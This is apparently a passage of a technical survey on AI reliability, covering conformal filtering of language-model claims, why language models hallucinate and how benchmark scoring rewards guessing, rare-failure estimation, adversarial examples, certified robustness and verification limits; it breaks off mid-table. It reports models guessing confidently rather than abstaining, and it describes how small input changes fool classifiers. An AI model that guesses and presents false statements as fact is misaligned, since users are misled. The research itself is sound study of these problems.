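A language model can write so many answers that listing all the plausible ones is rarely practical. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto used conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims instead. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes any that score at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, people check the claims in a set of calibration answers and record the highest score given to a false claim in each answer. With 999 answers and a target of 90 percent, the threshold is the 900th smallest of these scores. After the deletions, a new answer has at least a 90 percent chance of containing no false claims.

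Deleting claims works poorly for mathematical reasoning, where a later step may depend on a deleted one. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) therefore mapped which steps depend on which, and kept a step only if they also kept the steps that support it. On mathematical problems, they reached 90 percent correctness by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80 percent of the original claims.

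The share of claims that survives matters because an empty answer contains no errors and so always satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it can be weaker for medicine than for film trivia. In 2024, John Cherian and colleagues addressed both problems with a method that accounts for the topic and accepts a lower probability of correctness on hard questions to keep useful content. None of these methods protects users whose questions differ from those in the calibration set.

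### Why language models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models make. They argue that pretraining produces these errors even if the training text contains none, and that later training and testing reward guessing.

The first part of the argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a list in which half the entries are true statements drawn from the training text and half are plausible false ones chosen at random. The model's probabilities can serve as a classifier for this list. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

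generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error is the probability that the model writes a false statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the threshold and how often the training text does.

In the proof, the classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, the model gives them less probability than they have in the training text, so other statements must get more. When false statements greatly outnumber valid ones and δ is small, most of this extra probability goes to false statements.

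A question about a person's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong about 10 percent of the list and δ is near zero, at least 19 percent of the model's answers are false. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold would lower the loss.

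Birthdays are especially hard because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used a method of Alan Turing's to derive a lower bound on errors about such facts. Turing used the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about one in five. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model trained to imitate such text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

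The 2025 version of the theorem also covers questions and the answer "I don't know", but it subtracts a correction that is large for small data sets. With N training examples, the correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. If 20 percent of the facts appear once and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent for a million examples and 18 percent for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be raised much for large data sets.

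These results do not imply that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it imitates its training text poorly, so its δ is large. This kind of calibration also differs from reporting confidence accurately, which a model can do even if it abstains whenever it is unsure.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

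After pretraining, developers could teach models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure, but most benchmarks discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses.

They propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points for a target of 90 percent. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t.

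Figures that OpenAI published in 2025 show that the scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 percent. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention earns none, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

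Some later evidence supports the theory. Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns (2025) trained small models on artificial data, varying the share of facts that appeared only once, and hallucinations increased with that share. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating as few as 5 percent of the training examples, which reduced hallucinations by up to 40 percent. Both findings agree with the bound, though the experiments were much smaller in scale than a commercial chatbot. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark that deducts a point for every wrong answer. Only three of the models it tested scored above zero, so the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

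Critics doubt that companies will want models that abstain often. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in 2025 that users would leave a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30 percent of their questions, and that estimating confidence reliably would make every answer more expensive. And a penalty helps only if a model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On τ-bench, most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were hardly more confident when right than when wrong, so abstaining more often would have removed right and wrong answers in similar proportions.

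The theory also doesn't account for how serious an error is, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. Searching the web can supply facts missing from the training data, but under the usual scoring, a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

### Failures too rare to sample

Conformal prediction and calibration limit common errors, but they can't show that a disaster will happen less than once in a billion uses. Importance sampling is one way to estimate such low rates. Researchers draw cases from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then reduce the weight of each failure to compensate. If the alteration makes a failing case 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate can still be far too low if the altered distribution misses some way of failing.

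*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with a method that fits a curve to a model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extends it to rare ones. On small language models, both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to AI agents. It retrains the model's weights to make a failure more likely, without needing any examples of that failure to start with.

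The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate failure rates from a network's weights without running the network. This kind of calculation is easy for a single neuron. Suppose the input z follows a standard bell curve and the neuron outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by 0.006.

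*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many signals, so its input nearly follows a bell curve. The method calculates the mean and spread of the signals in each layer from those in the layer before. It also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

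The researchers prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, but the experiments used the neuron described above. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling.

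The advantage was greatest for rare events. The method estimated how often a network's final signal would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random trials. By the rule of three, that many trials without exceeding the threshold would support an upper limit of 0.05 percent. The method estimated probabilities near 0.0002 percent with a typical error below 30 percent. That error is an average over many random networks, so unlike the rule of three, it does not give a limit for any particular network.

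The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains how such estimates could make training safer. If a dangerous event is very rare, ordinary training may never encounter or correct it. Developers could instead train a network to lower the event's estimated probability. The researchers have used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

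The main obstacle is that useful networks are trained rather than random, and training creates particular departures from the bell curve that the current method doesn't track. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of very small trained networks, the researchers calculated the error rate of a network with 10 parameters as 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They roughly matched sampling for a network with 32 parameters. They have not yet done so for one with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers, and would consider success a major breakthrough. By comparison, the random network with four hidden layers has more than 300,000 weights.

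| Network | Weights | Estimates from weights, compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | Trained | Far more efficient |
| 32 parameters | Trained | About as efficient |
| 432 parameters | Trained | Not yet competitive |
| 2 hidden layers, 256 wide | Random | About 1,000 times as efficient |
| 4 hidden layers, 256 wide | Random | About 10 to 100 times as efficient |
| 8 hidden layers, 256 wide | Random | Less efficient at the highest order tested |
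| 32 layers, 256 wide | Random | Less accurate than well-chosen sample points |

The last row comes from a public contest that ARC launched in June 2026 because its methods break down as networks get deeper. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's unofficial summary, reports that one team reduced the error of ARC's published approach by 77 percent. The result was still about eight times worse than running the network on carefully spaced inputs. Another entry by the same team combined the two approaches, using a calculation from the weights to correct a sampled estimate, and cut the error by 18 percent.

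AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for the second round. These networks should suit ARC's approach better, since Wu and colleagues conjecture that the approach's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio falls from 1/8 in the first round to 1/64 in the second, which is also the ratio for the network with four hidden layers.

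All these methods also require an exact mathematical description of the inputs. Researchers can provide one for random noise or a board game, but not for the people who will apply for loans next year or the questions users will ask a chatbot.

The wider programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, set out in *Competing with sampling*. Roughly, the conjecture is that a method that analyses a network's structure should always be able to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling, if it also receives suitable information about how training produced the network. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N for N samples, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. The researchers had also made a stronger conjecture, that structural methods could always reduce the error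 enough to make this sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports several problems where this is possible. It also reports a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves the stronger conjecture in general but leaves the matching sampling principle open.

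## Stability under small changes: certificates and proved barriers

A certificate is a proof, for one model and one input, that the output stays the same for every change to the input within a stated range. Conformal prediction limits how often a model is wrong across many ordinary cases, but it doesn't show whether a small change to the input would alter a particular answer. Most research on certificates concerns image classifiers, because small changes to a picture are easy to define and inspect.

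### Changes too small to notice

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers mislabel photographs with changes too small for people to see. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "frog" because "frog" scores 1 point higher than "truck", and a change of 1 in any number would move this lead by 0.1. Changing one number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the lead by only 0.0004. But if all 3,072 numbers change by this much in the direction that favours "truck", the effects add up to 1.2 and the label changes. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.02. A classifier can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still be unstable.

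Researchers limit either the largest change to any one number or the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per number, and changing every number by that much gives a length of 1.74.

### Defences that failed

Many early defences were added to a finished classifier to clean up pictures or detect altered ones. They often did well in their inventors' tests but badly in later ones. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven, including some that changed the network itself, mainly made harmful changes harder for testers to find and did little to make the classifier more stable. The three researchers used better tests to defeat six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences both used adversarial training,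 which changes how the network learns. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes an arms race between training methods and ever stronger tests. Most researchers now test with AutoAttack, which combines four search methods. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the original evaluations, which had usually overestimated robustness. Even when the best test finds no harmful change, one may still exist. Researchers therefore turned to training methods that build in stability, and to proofs.

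### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, changes the objective. Instead of the loss on each training example, it minimizes the highest loss that any allowed change to the example could cause:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. The inner maximization searches for the most harmful change to example i, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce that harm.

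The inner problem can be solved exactly for the one-parameter loan model. Suppose a borrower with a loan-to-income ratio of 1 has defaulted, and the ratio could be off by 0.1. If w is positive, the most harmful error makes the loan look safer, so training uses a ratio of 0.9. At w = 1 this raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.34. For a neural network, developers can only approximate the inner maximum with several gradient steps per example, so training takes several times as much computation. The search may also miss the most harmful change, so adversarial training gives no guarantee.

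Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with standard ones to measure how much this training reduces ordinary accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies about 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.3 percent when AutoAttack can make changes of up to 8/255. The best standard model reaches 99.5 percent on unaltered pictures. Among networks with exactly the same architecture, robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so the loss may be smaller now.

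### Bounds carried through the layers

Interval bound propagation produces proofs by replacing each input and each neuron's output with a range. If each input x may change by up to ε, its range is x − ε to x + ε. When a neuron adds up weighted inputs, the half-width of the sum's range is the sum of the inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Most current networks then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so the method applies it to both ends of the range. If the lowest possible score for "frog" is still above the highest possible score for every other category, no allowed change can alter the label.

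The ranges are valid but often too wide, because the method ignores that neurons share inputs. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons pass it on unchanged, and the output is their difference plus 0.1. The true output is always 0.1, but the calculated range runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so the method can't prove that the output is positive. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

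Certified training adds the calculated worst case to the objective, so that training finds weights that keep the ranges narrow. This restricts the network and lowers its accuracy. Newer methods combine this worst case, which is too pessimistic, with the one from adversarial training, which may be too optimistic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained this way, including one for CIFAR-10 that is 83.5 percent accurate on unaltered pictures and has a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent for changes of up to 2/255. A network that gives every picture the same label is stable but useless, so certified accuracy counts only pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a proof of stability exists.

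Progress has been slow for larger changes. At 8/255, the best network in the same set has an accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. The original interval method had already reached 48.9 and 35.3 percent, according to *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also found that progress had stalled for larger changes, and that the early methods perform much better than previously reported.

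### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how fast a network's score can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if a change of length r in the input never changes the output by more than Kr. If a positive score means "frog" and a negative one "truck", an input x with score f(x) keeps its label under any change shorter than |f(x)|/K. In the one-parameter loan model with w = 2, the predicted probability of default has a Lipschitz constant of w/4, or 0.5. An error of 0.05 in the loan-to-income ratio therefore moves the prediction by at most 2.5 percentage points.

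*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that almost every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but developers need to know its value and keep it small. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is often far too high. For example, if each of 20 layers can at most double the size of a change, the product is about a million, even if no single change is doubled by every layer. Developers can avoid this problem by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of their input and so have a constant of exactly 1.

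Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation, and most networks trained this way had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to update the matrices with less computation and trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. These networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind. The certificate holds with certainty and takes only one run of the network to compute. However, the method excludes attention, the operation at the core of most language models, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

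### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one with attention. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the resulting label can't change within a certain distance of the picture, the radius. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), a position paper, gives the formula as

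R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If only p₁ is known, we can set p₂ to 1 − p₁, because the runner-up's probability can't exceed that, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With noise σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

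The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the altered one. For a given probability on the first cloud, the classifier most sensitive to the change divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. For that classifier, a change of length r lowers the probability from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. The probability reaches 0.5 at r = 0.64, and any other classifier with the same starting probability stays at or above 0.5 for changes up to that length.

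The lower bound comes from sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 percent. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius at that confidence is only 1.9. More noise allows larger radii but obscures the picture. Smoothing can be added to an already trained classifier, but it works much better if the network was trained on noisy pictures.

A radius of 0.64 is also smaller than it sounds. A network that classifies ImageNet pictures typically receives 150,528 numbers per picture. If a change of length 0.64 is spread equally across them, each number moves by less than half the smallest difference an image file can record.

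### How robust current classifiers are

These results come from the studies by Bunzel and by Ladner and colleagues, and from the 2025 paper on block reflector layers, which also limit the Lipschitz constant.

| Pictures | Allowed change | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | Adversarial | 93.6% | 75.3% | Tests |
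| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | Certified, with intervals | 57.2% | 35.5% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per number | Certified, with intervals | 83.5% | 66.0% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.5 | Adversarial | 95.5% | 87.3% | Tests |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.14 | Lipschitz | 81.6% | 70.6% | Proof |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per number | Adversarial | 75.1% | 44.8% | Tests |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 per number | Certified, with intervals | 41.9% | 28.4% | Proof |
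| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | Adversarial | 78.8% | 62.1% | Tests |

A developer who wants a proof instead of test results has to give up about 40 percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Nobody knows how much of the tested model's 75.3 percent would remain after a better search for small changes that fool it.

A certificate for one kind of change may give little protection against another. The Lipschitz network with 70.6 percent certified accuracy keeps only 21 percent accuracy in tests that change each number in the input by up to 8/255. The total length of such a change can be twelve times the certified limit. Larger natural changes also fall outside these limits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites studies in which shifts and rotations fooled leading models, and colour changes that preserved brightness reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10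 pictures to below 10 percent.

### What robustness costs

Stability under small changes can require more training data. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem in which each input is +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus random noise. The learner must work out from examples which sign each input has in each class. With 150,528 inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 10, a classifier that uses a single example as its weights is right about more than 99.9 percent of new cases, because many weak signals add up. But if every input can change by up to 0.5, changes chosen to exploit the noise in the weights make the classifier almost always wrong. Averaging 30 examples removes enough noise to restore accuracy to about 99.9 percent under the worst changes.

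Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs extra data to be robust in problems of this kind. In one version, a single example is always enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The extra data can be synthetic. On CIFAR-10, larger models and large sets of synthetic pictures improve robustness, but it levels off near 90 percent, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too.

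Robustness can also conflict with accuracy. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a classification problem with one strong input and many weak ones. The strong input indicates the right class 95 percent of the time. The weak inputs combined are almost always right, but small changes can reverse them. They proved that any classifier with 99 percent accuracy on this problem has at most 19 percent accuracy under the worst small change. A classifier that uses only the strong input has 95 percent accuracy with or without the change.

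Photographs may not have this structure. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that any two CIFAR-10 pictures from different categories differ by at least 0.21 in at least one pixel value, about seven times the usual limit on changes of 8/255. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on these pictures. The loss of accuracy in practice may come from training methods and limited data rather than an unavoidable conflict between the two goals.

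### The case for very large networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argue that a model needs far more parameters to fit data stably than merely to fit it. Suppose a model with p parameters is trained on n examples with d inputs each and noisy labels. If its training error is below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p). Keeping that constant near 1 therefore takes roughly nd parameters, whereas fitting the data alone takes roughly n.

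The proof resembles the counting argument behind the simplest generalization bound. It assumes isoperimetry, which implies that a slowly changing function is nearly constant across typical inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L then matches the noise with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them can match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the law.

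For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the theorem's unknown constants, the network with 1.65 million parameters that Zhang and colleagues used to memorize random labels would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10. This is one reason networks with many more parameters than examples could be useful.

The result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a bound without it, √(n/p), which does not depend on the number of inputs, d. For the same network this bound is only 0.17, which is too low to rule out stability. Real pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures, so the effective d is probably well below 3,072. The original theorem also concerns numerical predictions, though *The Price of Robustness* (2026) makes a similar case for classifiers.

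The law gives a necessary condition for stability, not a sufficient one. Larger image classifiers are generally more robust on ImageNet, but the 2025 study of scaling reports that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

### Verifying a finished network

Formal verification answers a precise question about a trained network, such as whether any allowed change to a picture can alter its label. A verifier first calculates bounds, usually tighter than the interval method's. If these don't settle the question, it divides the problem into cases, for example by assuming that a ReLU neuron is on in one case and off in the other, and calculates new bounds for each. It continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With 50 undecided neurons there could be 2⁵⁰ cases (about a quadrillion), but good bounds usually rule out most of them early.

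In the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that may change | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences for safety | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
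| Warning aircraft of collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| ImageNet | 138 million | One pixel to all | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. The largest network produced no failures, but there were only 18 questions about it, some about a single pixel. The small transformers were much harder, partly because attention involves operations that are difficult to bound. The organisers of several picture benchmarks had also removed the easy cases. These networks are all tiny compared with large language models, so proving whole AI systems safe would need verification on a far larger scale.

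Time limits affect certified accuracy too. Ladner and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 60.3 percent at 2/255 for a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network and 66.0 percent for the narrower one. But the verifier reached no answer for the wider network within 1,000 seconds on 14.3 percent of pictures. Its true figure could therefore be as high as 74.6 percent, and it may be the more robust of the two. Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing verifiers ever more time.

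Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but that benchmark contains few cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty proof might go undetected. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

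Rounding can also make a proof fail in practice. Many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

### Why exact verification is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exactly verifying a ReLU network, which means deciding whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could quickly find one whenever one exists could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

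The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. Consider the condition "a or b or not c", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the condition is false and 0 otherwise. With one neuron for each condition, the total output is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. Other neurons exclude values between 0 and 1 by computing, for example, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Deciding whether the network can output 0 is then as hard as solving the puzzle, which is NP-complete even with only three letters per condition.

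This result concerns the hardest networks, and practical ones can be much easier to verify. The competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 letters each. Trying every combination of 100 letters would take about 10³⁰ attempts, but four verifiers solved all 100 networks. The best verifiers also now settle each question about the aircraft networks within two minutes, whereas some questions took days and others never finished when researchers first tried them. Developers can also avoid the problem by accepting a method that sometimes gives no answer, such as intervals or Lipschitz constants, or by training networks that are easy to verify.

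### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved a limit in *PNAS* that differs from NP-completeness, which more computing power could in principle overcome. They studied inverse problems, such as reconstructing a medical image from incomplete measurements. For some of these problems, an accurate and stable network exists, but no algorithm can compute it to a set accuracy, even with unlimited time and data.

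They proved that the limit can depend on the accuracy required. For some problems, no algorithm can reliably compute a network correct to three digits. An algorithm can reach two digits, but only if the amount of training data is unlimited. It can reach one digit with a fixed, small amount. The same pattern can occur at any higher number of digits.

A problem can have a solution for every input even though no algorithm can compute one for all of them. For example, consider the problem of finding nonnegative numbers x and y that satisfy x + ay = 1 and have the smallest possible sum. If a is slightly below 1, the solution is x = 1 and y = 0. If a is slightly above 1, x is 0 and y is just under 1. Suppose an algorithm receives increasingly precise approximations of a, each of which may be slightly too high or too low. If it reads 1.0, 1.00, 1.000 and so on, then whenever it stops, a could still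 be on either side of 1, and no answer is close to both solutions.

The theorem therefore assumes that an algorithm receives only approximations of real numbers, and that it must come close to the exact solution. In the small problem, finding numbers whose sum is almost the smallest possible is easy, and for many purposes that is enough. It may not be in medicine, where two very different images could fit the same measurements almost equally well.

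The theorem also covers specially constructed families of problems, but it does not apply to some others. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) notes that Antun, Colbrook and Hansen also proved that, under certain conditions, algorithms can compute accurate, stable networks for useful problems, such as reconstructing images from sparse measurements of their frequencies, as in some magnetic resonance scans.

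*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, any training method that fixes the network's architecture in advance produces either an inaccurate or an unstable network, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. The result requires a fixed architecture, because the size an accurate and stable network needs depends on the problem. Developers normally fix the architecture before training, but they can choose another if the first one fails.

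### Digital hardware and legal demands

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) separates problems that no algorithm can solve from those where a solution exists but no algorithm can learn it from data. Both kinds occur with real numbers. For example, an algorithm that sees only approximations of an input, however precise, cannot always decide whether the input is at least 0.5, because every approximation of exactly 0.5 also fits a slightly smaller number. The paper also proves that no algorithm can predict in general when an approximate solution will fail.

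These barriers disappear when both the inputs and the parameters come from a finite set, as they do on an actual computer. A program could in principle check every version of a CIFAR-10 picture within 8/255, but there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, of them. Exact verification of a digital image classifier is therefore limited by time, not computability. For a medical scan or a physical measurement, a computability problem remains, because Boche and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always determine which rounded values faithfully represent the original ones.

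Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok have shown that some inverse problems are not computable on digital hardware. *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?* (Kutyniok, 2024) concludes that truly reliable AI might require analog hardware, such as chips modelled on the brain, or quantum computers. The supporting theory describes a machine that stores and processes real numbers exactly, but physical devices have noise and limited precision. A standard quantum computer can compute only what a digital one could compute given enough time. It is therefore doubtful that new hardware would remove the barrier.

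The three mathematicians also apply their results to law. They interpret transparency as requiring that people can retrace how an algorithm reached its result and rely on its correctness, and they argue that digital computers can't always meet this requirement for inverse problems. This standard is stricter than the law usually sets. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness from high-risk systems. A developer may be able to show this for a particular system even if no method works for every problem.

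More practically, Kutyniok proposes giving legal terms such as the "Right to Explanation" a precise mathematical meaning, so that companies can't interpret them to suit their economic interests. She adds that an explanation can meet a legal requirement only if the method that produced it is reliable, and that people often ignore this.

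## Explanations made after training, and when they mislead

Kutyniok's condition that an explanation must come from a reliable method is hard for post-hoc explanations to meet, because there is usually nothing to check them against. A lender can compare a predicted default with what the borrower later did, but has no record of why a network gave an applicant a 94 percent risk of default. Researchers therefore test explanation methods indirectly, for instance on networks that have learned nothing.

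### Shapley values

An attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a score for how much it influenced one output. Many attributions use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose a loan model predicts a 10 percent risk of default on average. For one applicant, it would predict 30 percent from the loan size alone, 16 percent from income alone and 50 percent from both. If we reveal the loan size first, it adds 20 percentage points and income adds another 20. If we reveal income first, it adds 6 points and the loan size adds 34. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders, which gives the loan size 27 points and income 13. These add up to the 40 points between this applicant's prediction and the average.

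With any number of inputs, the value of input j is

φⱼ = average over all orders of [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where S is the set of inputs revealed before j, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only those inputs. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, among them that the shares add up to the total and that a member who never adds anything gets nothing. Twenty inputs have about a million possible sets S, so software often estimates the average from a sample. The best-known version for machine learning is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

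### An input and its exact copy

A model normally can't run with an input missing, so v(S) depends on how the method fills in the missing values. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ is an applicant's debt in thousands of dollars according to a credit bureau, and x₂ is the same figure copied from the application form. The average debt is 10 and this applicant's is 30, so the method divides the difference of 20 between the two inputs.

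Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs using data from people who match the applicant on the known ones. Everyone with x₂ = 30 also has x₁ = 30, so knowing x₂ alone moves the expected output to 30. Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs using data from the whole population. Setting x₂ to 30 then changes nothing, because the function doesn't use x₂.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
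|---|---|---|
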